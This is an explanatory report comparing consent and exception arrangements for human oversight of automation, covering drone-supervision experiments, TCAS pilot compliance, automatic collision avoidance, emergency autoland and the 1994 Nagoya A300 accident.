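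The agents failed their first such test in 2025. In an account published by CANSO, an association of air traffic service providers, the project blames a lack of processing power and calls the underlying design sound. That may be right, but an agent that makes good decisions too slowly still can't do a controller's job. According to Aerospace America, the next milestone was a 2026 experiment in which an agent would receive real-time information about aircraft. In June 2026, NATS (2026) showed Bluebird to European partners in its research laboratory.

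## Experiments that compare consent and exception directly

Westin's experiment with Irish controllers is one of the few that tested both management by consent and management by exception on the same task. Most of the others use simulated drones. In the 2000s a military drone such as the Predator needed a crew of two, and the US armed forces wanted one person to supervise several drones at once. One person can't fly several aircraft by hand, so computers would have to do most of the work, and designers had to decide which actions should wait for the operator's approval.

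In an experiment by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), 12 people supervised one, two or four simulated drones under manual control, management by consent and management by exception. The computer's advice was either always correct or correct 95 percent of the time. Management by consent did best overall. Reynolds (2009), in *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences*, a master's thesis on drone operators, credits it with more efficient missions and greater situation awareness than management by exception. A review by Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues (2007), *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, adds that operators also seemed to trust the system most under consent. (A UAV is an unmanned aerial vehicle, or drone.)

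Consent probably beat manual control because the computer saved the operators work. Its advantage over exception is harder to explain, since an operator who agrees with the computer has less to do under exception. With advice that was at least 95 percent correct, the window model predicts that exception would be better unless a wrong action did more than 19 times as much harm as a missed one. But the model assumes that operators check equally well under both arrangements. The greater situation awareness under consent suggests that they didn't, perhaps because having to approve each action made them look at it.

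Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues ran a follow-up in 2004, and later accounts of it conflict. Cummings and Mitchell write in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that the advantage of consent did not recur and that there was no difference between consent and exception. But they also co-wrote the review with Bruni and colleagues, which reports an advantage for consent in both studies. Reynolds writes that exception led to more workload and worse performance in the follow-up, but also that participants typically dealt with images themselves instead of leaving them to the automation. People who do that gain nothing from a timed veto and still have to work against a countdown, which could explain the extra workload. Because these accounts conflict, the follow-up is weak evidence for either approach.

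### A countdown that almost nobody used

Reynolds repeated the comparison with 24 university students: eight studying to be pilots, eight to be air traffic controllers, and eight studying human factors. A simulated drone flew a fixed route and took photographs at 15 points. Each photograph showed at least one ground vehicle, and the computer drew a red box around any that it classified as a threat. It was right 80 percent of the time.

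Under consent, the students had to accept or reject every photograph. Under exception, the computer processed each photograph after 15 seconds unless the student acted first, and a hold button restarted the 15 seconds. Meanwhile, the students had to watch for intruding aircraft and changes in a row of lights that showed the drone's condition.

Each student flew both versions. They handled 95.5 percent of the photographs correctly under consent and 95.6 percent under exception, taking an average of 3.5 seconds under consent and 3.7 seconds under exception. Their ratings of workload and situation awareness were also nearly identical. Reynolds had expected consent to improve accuracy and awareness, and exception to save time and effort.

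The two versions gave the same results because no student let the countdown finish more than once. Each student therefore decided at least 93 percent of the photographs, and in the window model the choice of arrangement matters only for the rest. Even if every student had left one photograph to the computer, average accuracy would have fallen by only about one percentage point. Westin's controllers also seldom let their window run out.

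The students had good reasons to act early. The computer was wrong about one photograph in five, most threats were easy to recognize at a glance, and the best performer won $100. An operator at the end of a long shift, supervising a system that has made no mistakes all week, has much less reason to act early.

An earlier experiment by Wasson (2005) with the same simulated mission may show what happens when people use the countdown a little more. Reynolds reports that Wasson's participants averaged 4.6 seconds per photograph under consent and 6.0 under exception, with accuracy of 89 and 88 percent. If under exception they left some photographs to the 15-second timer and handled the rest as quickly as under consent, they would have left about 13 percent to the timer. The computer would have gotten 80 percent of those right, lowering overall accuracy from 89 percent to just under 88. This matches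 what the window model predicts, though the match may be a coincidence because the difference is only one percentage point.

Leaving photographs to the computer didn't reliably free the participants for other work. Wasson's participants responded to intruding aircraft slightly faster under management by exception than under management by consent (8.0 seconds versus 8.8), but they responded to the warning lights more slowly (11.0 seconds versus 8.9).

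### Weapons that fire unless somebody objects

Cummings and Mitchell set a harder task, in which twelve students and military personnel each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defenses. The drones flew themselves, but the operators had to change the plan when a new threat appeared, a drone developed a fault, or headquarters added or canceled work. Each participant completed one 30-minute session with 7 unexpected events and another with 13, some of which came in quick succession.

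Cummings and Mitchell divided the participants into four groups of three and gave each group a different kind of decision support. One group had the mission schedule as a table of text, and another had it as a colored timeline. A third group had the timeline with predictions of when the operator would be overloaded and suggestions for avoiding the overload. Participants in these three groups armed and fired the weapons themselves.

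In the remaining group, the computer armed the weapons and fired them when an armed drone was at its assigned target during the permitted period. A colored box appeared up to 30 seconds before each arming or firing, and the operator could use it to veto the action. The simulation ran about four times faster than real time, so if the 30 seconds were simulated time, the operator had less than eight real seconds.

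In the calmer session, the kind of support made no detectable difference to performance scores. In the busier session, the group with suggestions scored significantly worse than the others, while the group with a veto scored about as well as those with the table or the plain timeline. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), a fuller account of the experiment, reports that performance was best under management by exception on several measures. It also reports that drones destroyed friendly targets more often under exception.

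The operators could make this kind of mistake when headquarters canceled a target by text chat. The computer did not check the chat before firing, so the operator had to connect the message with the coming strike and stop it. The 12 participants destroyed eight wrong targets, seven of them in the busier session. Those with a veto destroyed more wrong targets than those with the timeline or the suggestions.

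Cummings and Mitchell attribute this to complacency and automation bias. The operators with a veto had the least to do and were best at answering questions about the current situation, but no better than the others at predicting what would happen next. They apparently watched the screens in their spare time without checking upcoming strikes against the latest orders.

The evidence for automation bias is weak, however. The differences in wrong strikes were not statistically significant, and the group with the text table, whose members fired every weapon by hand, also destroyed more wrong targets than the two groups in between. Both these operators and those with a veto may have lost track of the orders. If so, a request for approval might not have helped, because an operator who missed the cancellation would see nothing wrong with the strike.

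It's also hard to choose between arrangements by their overall performance scores, because the score adds points for correct strikes and subtracts them for wrong ones. If the penalty is small enough, a system can score well while hitting more wrong targets. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that management by exception may not be acceptable for releasing weapons, even if it improves overall performance, but may suit less dangerous work such as reconnaissance.

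The experiment doesn't contradict the earlier result in favor of consent, because no participant ever had the chance to approve or refuse a strike that the computer had prepared. Cummings and Mitchell treat the group with suggestions as the closest match to Ruff's consent condition, and that group did worst. But the suggestions were about the schedule. To follow one, the operator had to ask an outside agency to delay a strike. The agency would almost certainly agree if asked 15 minutes ahead, but never at the last moment. In the busier session, this group made many such requests, which added to their workload. They also treated an overload predicted for 10 or 15 minutes later as if it were as likely as one predicted within five. The poor scores are evidence against that way of presenting forecasts, so Cummings, Bruni and colleagues go too far when they cite the experiment as evidence that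 performance can fall sharply under consent.

Some participants in the busier session had more to do than they could manage. One concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to supervise all four, missed six targets, and left one drone circling for nearly five minutes before noticing that it had stopped following the plan. If an operator neglects a drone under management by consent, it waits at the target without firing, whereas under management by exception it attacks, even if headquarters has canceled the strike.

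Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, used waiting times to estimate how many drones one person can supervise. A drone may have to wait because the operator is working out what to do with it, because other drones are ahead of it in the queue, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs attention. Management by exception should reduce the first two kinds of delay. The third remained, and it lowered the predicted number of drones by 36 percent compared with a model that had no waiting. Mitchell and colleagues also found that most of the waiting came from a lack of situation awareness, and concluded that this would limit how many vehicles one person can supervise.

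### When the computer's help is wrong or missing

In *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world*, Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002) studied what happens when operators lose automated help. Participants dealt with faults in a simulated system that controlled a spacecraft's atmosphere. At the lowest level of automation, a computerized guide helped them find the fault. At the middle level, the computer diagnosed the fault and advised them on how to fix it. At the highest level, the computer also carried out the repair, subject to the operator's approval or veto. The help failed completely in 10 percent of the trials.

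While the automation worked, it made diagnoses faster and more accurate and reduced the operators' workload. Lorenz and colleagues found that when it failed, the time to identify a fault increased more at the middle level of automation than at the highest, where operators had been given the most help. They concluded from the information operators consulted that those who didn't have to carry out repairs had used the time to study the faults.

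Like the experiments with typed clearances, this suggests that manual work doesn't necessarily keep an operator informed. But it doesn't show whether consent or exception is better, because the highest level covered both approval and veto. A complete failure is also probably easier to notice than a wrong answer. An operator knows a diagnosis is needed when none appears, but may approve a repair based on one that is plausible but wrong.

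The drone operators with a veto also had time to spare but still hit canceled targets. Perhaps the difference was where operators had to look. In the spacecraft simulation, operators studied the same readings while the computer was working that they needed when it failed, whereas the drone operators had to remember a message in a chat window. Lorenz and colleagues say that automatic repairs help people understand faults only if the display makes the relevant information easy to find.

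*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarizes later experiments for the US Air Force in which participants assigned tasks to simulated drones and planned their routes. In the first, participants took longer to plan routes when the automation did more of the work, because they checked its imperfect suggestions. In a later experiment, participants with more automated routing seemed to become complacent and missed an error that came after a series of correct routes. Participants who did more of the routing themselves were less affected by the automation's reliability.

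Participants also did better when task assignment and route planning were automated to a similar degree. When one was highly automated and the other was not, they seemed to lose track of what the computer would do for them. A designer who requires consent for dangerous actions and allows exception for routine ones may therefore create a new problem, because the operator has to remember which actions need consent. An operator who expects a request for consent will take its absence to mean that nothing is about to happen. Ruff and Calhoun's experiments varied how many steps the computer handled and didn't test this exact mixture, but the risk seems real.

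Requiring an operator's approval does not guarantee that the operator will check what the computer proposes. Dunlap and colleagues (2006) designed a system for armed drones in which the operator could accept the computer's plan, reject it or submit another. According to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, the operators in one experiment "had become attenuated to automatically accepting the usually correct proposals," and at higher levels of automation the drones destroyed more objects that weren't targets. Ruff's participants did better under management by consent even though the advice they received was also nearly always right, so reliable automation doesn't always lead operators to approve proposals without checking them.

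### Who decides when to change the arrangement

An operator may also have to approve switching the automation on. Inagaki describes an experiment by Hilburn, Molloy and colleagues (1993) in which the computer switched automation on when a critical event occurred, either with the operator's approval or without it. Performance was slightly worse without the approval step.

But approval depends on an operator who is fit to give it. Inagaki also cites Harris, Hancock and Arthur (1993), who found that tired people were less likely to turn automation on, even when they were supposed to use it. A year later, Harris and colleagues found that leaving the decision to the operator could be less beneficial when the workload might change abruptly. None of these experiments tested a veto window, but they suggest that tiredness can keep people from accepting help when they need it most. The drone studies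 were unlikely to reveal this weakness of consent because their sessions were short.

Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, asked whether people trust automation that can take over a decision when time is short. They thought safety required such automation but that people might not accept it, so they analyzed participants' trust ratings. Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000) applied the same idea to managing faults in a simulated plant under time pressure. Like Inagaki's analysis of takeoffs, this research concerns when authority should move from the person to the computer, and does not test one fixed arrangement against another.

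The Air Force experiments tried something similar with image analysis. People did the task better when the computer adjusted the level of automation to their performance than when the level was fixed. Ruff and Calhoun then describe a test with 24 participants, in which the level changed with performance for half of them and at set times for the other half. The two groups' results did not differly significantly. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the change itself, which could have kept people alert. However, the level changed less often in the timed group, so the groups differed in more than what triggered the changes.

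In another experiment, participants could set the level of automation themselves. Highly extraverted people chose a level at which they had to respond only to veto the computer's recommendation, while less extraverted people chose one that required their consent. The correlation was very strong, though it doesn't show that either group chose well. If personality affects how people use automation, one or two unusual participants in a group of three can change the result of a small experiment.

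### What a dozen participants can establish

The direct comparisons and the experiment by Cummings and Mitchell differ in the operators' tasks and in whether the operators let the time window expire.

| Study | Task and workload | Window and reliability | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruff and colleagues, 2002 | One, two or four drones | Timed veto; advice 95% or 100% correct | Consent |
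| Ruff and colleagues, 2004 | Several drones, with images to process | Timed veto, seldom left to run out | Accounts conflict |
| Wasson, 2005 | 15 photographs and two side tasks | 15 s; 80% correct | Similar accuracy; consent was faster |
| Cummings and Mitchell | Four drones; 7 or 13 unexpected events | Up to 30 s; canceled targets not detected | No true consent group; veto group scored well but made more wrong strikes than two of the other three |
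| Reynolds | 15 photographs and two side tasks | 15 s; 80% correct | No difference |
| Westin | Conflicts between aircraft, in simpler and more complex traffic | 15 s; advice always worked | No difference |

What the operators did during the window explains much of the disagreement. Reynolds and Westin found no difference because their participants nearly always decided in time. Ruff's 2002 result suggests that requiring consent can also improve the operator's check. Cummings and Mitchell compared a veto with manual firing, so their results can't show whether asking for approval would have prevented the wrong strikes.

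Reynolds's finding is precise for a study of 24 people because each of them used both arrangements. Given how much the scores varied, the true difference in accuracy is unlikely to be more than about two percentage points in either direction. This is good evidence that the arrangements perform alike when the task is easy and the operator is paying attention, but it is very little evidence about how they compare when the operator has stopped watching.

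For estimating error rates, the number of wrong proposals often matters more than the number of participants. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, each group of three people had at most 15 opportunities to destroy a canceled target, about five per person. Even a group that made none of these errors could have had a true error rate as high as 18 percent.

Suppose that operators let 10 percent of wrong actions through under consent and 20 percent under exception. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 200 wrong proposals under each arrangement, and more if some participants are much more careful than others. If the automation is right 95 percent of the time, getting 200 wrong proposals would take 4,000 proposals under each arrangement. With twelve participants, each would have to handle about 330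 proposals under consent and another 330 under exception, and could get bored.

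## Automatic collision avoidance and emergency landing in service

Aircraft in service produce far more cases than a laboratory can. When Billings wrote in 1991, devices that detected other aircraft or rising ground only alerted the pilots, who had to fly the avoidance maneuver. This could work well, as airliner crashes into terrain had fallen sharply since ground-proximity warnings were introduced in 1975. Engineers have since let some aircraft fly the maneuver automatically, so the records of warning systems and automatic systems can be compared.

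### An instruction that the pilot has five seconds to follow

TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and estimates the time until each one is closest. The basic estimate is distance divided by closing speed, so two airliners 8.75 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 35 seconds. An FAA booklet in the SKYbrary collection gives 35 seconds as the threshold between 20,000 and 42,000 feet for a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend." The threshold for a traffic advisory, which only points out the other aircraft, is 48 seconds. At lower altitudes, the thresholds shrink to as little as 15 and 25 seconds respectively, and below about 1,000 feet above the ground TCAS gives no instructions. Longer thresholds would give more protection but also more unnecessary alerts.

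The design assumes that the pilot starts the maneuver within five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of normal gravity toward a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute. If the other aircraft's movements make the first instruction inadequate, TCAS strengthens or reverses it and assumes a response within 2.5 seconds. In Mueller and Lozito's simulator, crews typically took 41 seconds to answer a simple clearance to descend. TCAS leaves no time for that kind of check, and procedures require pilots to follow the instruction at once. The arrangement resembles management by consent only in that the aircraft continues as before if the pilot does nothing.

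Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, used a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace to study how pilots respond to TCAS instructions. In more than nine million flight hours, they found 1,176 first instructions that lasted at least eight seconds. They scored the responses in two ways and got very different results.

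| Scoring method | Followed | Too weak | No response | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, after 8 s | 38% | 24% | not separate | 34% | 5% |
| Strict, after 12 s | 55% | 17% | not separate | 17% | 11% |
| Allowing for reaction time, after 8 s | 55% | 31% | 9% | 1% | 4% |
| Allowing for reaction time, after 12 s | 54% | 28% | 6% | 1% | 11% |

The strict method compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the required one. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute when TCAS tells the crew to climb. A pilot who reacts after exactly five seconds and accelerates as the design assumes will change the vertical speed by about 1,450 feet per minute over the next three seconds. The aircraft is then still descending slowly, so the strict method can count this correct response as opposite to the instruction. The other method checks whether the pilot has made as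 much of the change as the time allowed. This test is fairer, and it reduces the 34 percent figure to nearly zero.

Only about 30 percent of pilots told to climb and 34 percent of those told to descend were following the instruction after eight seconds, even with the allowance for reaction time. Of the 38 crews who were flying level at that moment, 24 made no detectable change. Pilots followed instructions to level off much more often. These made up 65 percent of the total and often required only what the crew was about to do anyway.

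The radar recordings are imperfect evidence because they update every four seconds and don't show exactly when an instruction appeared. Michalski and Drozdowski didn't investigate why pilots failed to follow instructions, and some may have had a good reason. TCAS projects the aircraft's present path and doesn't account for a climbing crew's plan to stop 1,000 feet below the traffic. In a survey of 3,800 pilots by EUROCONTROL and IATA, the airlines' association, the main reason for not following an instruction was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. But pilots can be looking at the wrong aircraft, and the radar study also found poor responses at high altitudes, where seeing the traffic is less likely to explain them.

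According to the survey, pilots did not follow 15 percent of instructions, and 6 percent of responses were opposite to the instruction. Fortune (2015) reported on an earlier EUROCONTROL study of more than 800 flights, which found that about 25 percent of pilots failed to take the correct evasive action, rising to 36 percent for follow-up alarms. The three figures measure different things, so they don't show a trend. Memory may partly explain the gap between the survey and the radar data, since a pilot who responded weakly would probably remember having complied.

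None of the incidents in the earlier study led to an accident. Most TCAS instructions involve aircraft that would have missed each other anyway, so pilots can easily come to believe that a slow response is harmless. But it can be very dangerous when both aircraft are relying on coordinated instructions. In 2002, a Russian-built charter plane and a DHL cargo plane collided over southern Germany, killing 71 people. The charter crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of their TCAS instruction to climb, while the DHL crew followed their own TCAS instruction to descend.

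### Letting the autopilot fly the maneuver

Airbus added a mode that lets the autopilot, if it is on, fly the collision avoidance maneuver without pilot action. According to Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, a traffic advisory arms the mode and a resolution advisory engages it. The autopilot aims for a vertical speed 200 feet per minute inside the range that TCAS recommends. When the danger has passed, it returns the aircraft toward the altitude the crew had selected. A pilot who is flying by hand gets guidance on the main display instead. The crew can disconnect the autopilot and use the ordinary procedure at any time.

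This is management by exception with very little time to veto. At cruising altitude, the traffic advisory normally comes 13 seconds before the instruction, so the crew knows that the autopilot may act, but not whether it will climb or descend. The maneuver begins within three to five seconds of the instruction, according to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, an article last revised in 2022. A pilot can disconnect the autopilot in that time but can do little to check whether TCAS is right, so in practice the pilot's authority is mainly the power to override.

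Airbus analyzed more than 130,000 flights by A350s and A380s and found that crews kept the autopilot on in 91 percent of resolution advisories. Airbus takes this as a sign of confidence in the function, but the percentage is probably based on a small number of events. The European radar data contain about one initial resolution advisory per 7,000 flight hours. At that rate, the Airbus flights would have produced only about 150 if they averaged eight hours. Crews may also have left the autopilot on without checking the maneuver and agreeing with it, though the aircraft benefits from the maneuver either way.

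A simulation suggests that most of that benefit comes from automating the maneuver for pilots who would otherwise ignore the instruction. SESAR's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, a 2011 study from the European air traffic research program, estimated the risk of a near collision with TCAS as a percentage of the risk without it. With pilots flying the maneuvers and one in five ignoring the instruction, the risk was 32.3 percent. If every aircraft had the automatic function, responded after four seconds and let the autopilot complete the maneuver, it fell to 12.5 percent. If the pilots who would have ignored the instruction also refused the automatic maneuver, it fell only to 30.9 percent.

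More precise flying therefore accounted for 1.4 points of the 19.8-point improvement. Nearly all the rest came from maneuvers that otherwise would not have been flown. The key assumption is that a pilot who does not follow an instruction will also not stop the autopilot from following it. Airbus's 91 percent figure suggests this is mostly true, though pilots who disconnected the autopilot may have flown the maneuver correctly by hand.

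An automatic response can also be too slow. When the autopilot waited seven seconds and the same pilots still refused, the simulated risk rose to 38.6 percent, higher than with manual flying. The autopilot took just as long to follow a strengthened or reversed instruction, although TCAS is designed for a faster reaction to these. SESAR recommended a delay of no more than four seconds. The Airbus function's delay is three to five seconds, so it may exceed that limit.

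If the autopilot responds quickly and reliably, designers can have the system wait longer before issuing an instruction. In another simulation, SESAR reduced the warning time by three seconds and had the autopilot respond after two seconds. Fewer aircraft received instructions, because a few had time to level off or turn away first. Airbus also prevents needless instructions by having the autopilot slow the climb or descent if a traffic advisory appears when the aircraft has nearly reached its selected altitude. TCAS is then less likely to predict a collision, and the crew doesn't have to approve the change in vertical speed either.

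Pilots' organizations have been more willing to accept automatic avoidance than their later position on AI would suggest. IFALPA's *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto ACAS)* notes that the Airbus mode avoids overreactions and opposite reactions. IFALPA asks that pilots be able to fly the maneuver by hand with the same guidance, but it doesn't ask for a choice of maneuvers. A list of options would hinder pilots who have perhaps half a minute left while another crew's aircraft moves in coordination with theirs.

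Pilots may find some maneuvers harder to accept than others. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that an automatic response increased the share of runs in which pilots complied fully, but greatly reduced compliance with "crossing" climbs, in which the aircraft climbs through the other aircraft's altitude. Pilots may have taken over when they saw the aircraft begin to climb toward the traffic. If so, an automatic system would lose some of its advantage when the correct maneuver looks most dangerous.

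The effect on the whole fleet also depends on how many aircraft have the function switched on. In September 2021, about a third of A330s and slightly fewer A320-family aircraft had it enabled, and Airbus reported that many others needed only activation. TCAS itself is sometimes unavailable. Michalski and Drozdowski checked 122,068 airline flights over two weeks and found that 1.4 percent had no working TCAS for more than five minutes. Another 0.6 percent had it in a mode that gives traffic advisories but no instructions, in most cases probably because the crew had selected the wrong mode.

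### Waiting until the pilot should already have acted

Fighter pilots fly low and dive steeply on purpose, so a system that reacted to every descent toward the ground would be useless to them. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) therefore begins a recovery only "at the last instant," in the words of AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory. It predicts the aircraft's path using satellite navigation and a digital terrain map. Once the aircraft reaches a safe altitude, the system returns control to the pilot, according to Asia Times.

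A rough calculation shows how much extra height a pilot's response time requires. Suppose a fighter is diving at 30 degrees and 475 knots, losing 400 feet every second. If the computer pulls out at 5 g, the aircraft needs about 650 feet to level off. A warning that gave the pilot five seconds to respond, as TCAS does, would have to come 2,000 feet higher. On a low-level training flight, it would sound during many dives that the pilot had under control.

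The late start also makes the pilot's inaction stronger evidence that the pilot needs help. Suppose, hypothetically, that the pilot has lost consciousness in one of 1,000 dives. Five seconds before the last safe moment to pull up, 200 of the other pilots may not have started to do so, and acting then would interrupt 200 capable pilots for every one who needed help. Half a second before that moment, only two capable pilots may still not have started. In the window model, waiting raises q, the chance that the automatic action is right. Waiting also gives up nearly all of the veto window, but the pilot has had the whole dive in which to act.

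Defence Blog explains that Auto GCAS protects a pilot who is distracted, overloaded or unconscious, and that it needs no action from the pilot, who can still override it. Requiring approval would defeat the purpose, since such a pilot might not be able to respond. The override is needed because the map or the navigation could be wrong, or the pilot may have a reason to fly closer to the ground than the designers expected. Only an alert pilot can use the override, and will rarely need to, having usually pulled up before the system acts.

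Testing of the automatic ground collision avoidance system ended in 2010 after 103 evaluation flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to the U.S. Air Force. By 2016, more than 600 F-16s had the system, and the Air Force credited it with saving four pilots. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, later counted ten pilots and nine F-16s saved. That total is several years old and has probably grown. The system was added to the F-35 in 2019, but Asia Times reported about a year later that it had not yet saved an F-35A. A photograph in the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows that it was still in service on F-16s in March 2026.

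### How saves and false alarms get counted

Fighters saved by Auto GCAS are easy to count because the dive is recorded, the pilot survives, and the air force has good reason to publicize the event. One of those pilots, an Arizona Air National Guard flier with the call sign Ocho, traveled to California with his instructor to meet the people who had tested the system. They met in an auditorium named for a test pilot who died in 2001 when his F-16, which did not have Auto GCAS, hit the ground.

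A needless recovery is harder to count. The pilot may regain control within seconds and have only an annoyance to report. Even a recorded recovery can be hard to classify, because the pilot might have pulled up half a second later. With no failures in 1,670 test recoveries, the true rate at which the system fails when it should act is probably below 0.2 percent, but the tests don't measure how often it acts needlessly.

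Counting saves tends to exaggerate the number of crashes that Auto GCAS prevents. Without the system, a pilot who notices the ground late and just manages to pull up may leave no record, whereas the same dive with Auto GCAS might count as a save. Comparing crash rates per flight hour before and after installation would be better, provided that the aircraft flew similar missions. Even so, ten saved pilots are strong evidence of a benefit, because some of them must have been unable to recover on their own, and a needless recovery usually does little harm.

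TCAS has more complete records of activations, since the aircraft transmits each instruction to the ground. But airliners collide so rarely that no fleet's record can show how many collisions the Airbus function has prevented, so SESAR had to simulate them. Radar can show that pilots who followed an instruction passed farther from the other aircraft. In the close encounters that Michalski and Drozdowski examined, crews who followed an instruction to descend passed the other aircraft with an average vertical separation of 407 feet, and those who did the opposite passed within 60 feet. These figures come from only four cases and two cases, respectively.

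Service records also show the hazards that designers expected. Automation that acts on a false reading can cause an accident, as it did on the Boeing 737 MAX, and a count of accidents prevented does not include such cases.

### An unanswered prompt that ends in a landing

Emergency autoland takes over a whole flight. Garmin's version, which the FAA first approved in a small aircraft in 2020, is for a pilot who has collapsed or become confused from lack of oxygen. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself. The automatic sequence varies between aircraft. In one version, if the pilot hasn't touched anything for some time at high altitude, the avionics display a prompt to check that the pilot is alert. If nobody responds to that or to the stronger warnings that follow, the autopilot brings the aircraft down to where the air is thick enough to breathe. If there is still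 no response, the system chooses an airport by distance, runway, weather and fuel, announces the emergency by radio, lands the aircraft, and stops it on the runway.

The prompt tests whether anybody is there to object, so the pilot can answer it with a single button press and doesn't have to evaluate a plan. Because it appears only after a long silence, pilots are less likely to resent it than the artificial tasks that Billings warned against. It could still fail if a pilot with too little oxygen pressed the button by habit. The repeated stages help with the opposite error, in which a healthy pilot misses the first message.

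The first use in a real emergency, reported in December 2025, did not follow this pattern. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure over Colorado. According to its operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the system engaged automatically because cabin pressure was low. Both pilots put on oxygen masks and remained able to fly. They decided to leave the system on and monitor it, and the aircraft landed safely near Denver.

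The operator's reasons for the decision included cloud, ice, mountains and the unknown cause of the pressure loss. It also pointed out that the system was all or nothing, so the pilots could not keep some of its help and take back the rest. Billings saw the same difficulty in clearances that a pilot can only accept or refuse as a whole. Here the system's full plan was probably a good one, but a crew with a better airport in mind would have had to cancel everything to go there.

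The automatic radio message had told controllers that the pilot was incapacitated. From the ground, they could not tell whether the two people aboard were unconscious or had deliberately chosen not to intervene. The landing proved that the system could complete an emergency flight in bad conditions. It is weaker evidence that the system saved lives, because the pilots might have landed safely themselves. The incident is an unusually clear example of management by exception because the crew explained afterward that they had decided to let the system continue.

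### Limits that a pilot can push through

A pilot who can cancel an automatic maneuver may still be unable to fly a different one. The A320 has hard limits on steep banks, high angles of attack and other extreme maneuvers, which the pilot cannot exceed by pulling harder on the stick. McDonnell Douglas gave the MD-11 airliner soft limits, which yield to extra force, like the stiffened steering wheel that Inagaki and Sheridan described.

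Hard limits let a frightened pilot pull back fully without having to judge how much is too much. But designers must foresee every situation in which exceeding the limit would be less dangerous than staying within it. In 1985, a China Airlines 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific near San Francisco. The crew pulled out of the dive hard enough to seriously damage the aircraft, then landed it. A limit that kept the aircraft within its design loads might have prevented that recovery, although bank limits might also have kept it from rolling into the dive. Soft limits leave the choice to the pilot, and the extra force needed to exceed them makes an accidental override less likely. However, they also let a pilot who has misunderstood the situation exceed the limit.

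The MD-11 was highly automated in other ways. After certain equipment failures, it rearranged its own hydraulic, electrical and other systems, a job the crew did on earlier aircraft. But its designers refused to fully automate any irreversible action that would affect completion of the mission. Dumping fuel would be such an action, since the crew can't get the fuel back and may no longer be able to reach the destination. But if the computer switches pumps by mistake, the crew can switch back.

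By this rule, the Airbus function and Auto GCAS are good candidates for automation. An unnecessary climb uses some fuel and may bring the aircraft closer to other traffic, but the crew can usually return to the original altitude. Emergency autoland breaks the rule because once the aircraft has stopped on a runway at an unplanned airport, its mission is over. The pilot can cancel the landing during the descent, but only if conscious.

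The rule accounts for the harm from a wrong action but not the harm from doing nothing. That made sense on an MD-11, where two pilots were normally available to decide about the fuel. In a small aircraft whose only pilot has stopped responding, waiting for approval will eventually cause a crash, which is as irreversible as a landing and much worse.

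## Accidents and strikes that tested human control

A pilot who has lost consciousness can't object to an automatic landing, but people have also lost control of automated systems while awake, trained and trying hard to do the right thing. Investigators have reconstructed several of these accidents second by second, in more detail than any survey provides. Accident reports are good evidence of how human control fails but very poor evidence of how often it does, because investigators seldom examine flights where the crew switches off a malfunctioning autopilot and lands normally.

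### Pushing against the autopilot at Nagoya

On April 26, 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 was flying an approach to Nagoya, Japan, by hand and accidentally triggered the go lever at about 1,070 feet. The lever switches the automation to go-around mode, in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the captain noticed, told the first officer to disengage it, and warned twice more that the aircraft was in go-around mode. Thirteen seconds after the lever moved, both autopilots came on, for reasons that are not clear from the voice recording.

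The autopilots were now commanding a climb while the first officer pushed the control wheel forward to descend. Pushing moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail, but didn't disconnect the autopilots. They responded by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the larger surface that carries the elevators, in the opposite direction. Within 18 seconds the stabilizer was close to its nose-up limit. The elevators and stabilizer largely counteracted each other, so the aircraft continued toward the runway, and the main sign of trouble was that the control wheel was very hard to push.

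The captain took over at about 510 feet, 57 seconds after the first officer had triggered the lever. The autopilots were off by then, but the stabilizer was still in the position they had set. An anti-stall function had also added thrust, which raised the nose further. The captain gave up the landing, and the aircraft climbed steeply, lost speed and stalled. It hit the ground 100 seconds after the lever moved, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

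The aircraft would probably have climbed away safely if the pilots had left the controls alone once the autopilots came on, and the first officer could have continued the landing by hand if they had disconnected the autopilots at once. Instead, the first officer tried to override the autopilots with control inputs that the autopilots counteracted. The window model leaves out this kind of failure because it assumes that an operator who decides to stop an action can do so.

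The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed twelve factors in the accident. Seven concerned what the crew did or failed to understand, though the commission thought the design of the lever and an unclear manual had contributed to two of these. It also found that the aircraft had no direct warning that the stabilizer and elevators were working against each other. Airbus already had a software change that would have disconnected the autopilot if a pilot pushed hard enough in go-around mode above 400 feet. But it had only recommended the change, and China Airlines had not yet installed it on this aircraft, although A300 crews had reported three similar incidents by 1991.

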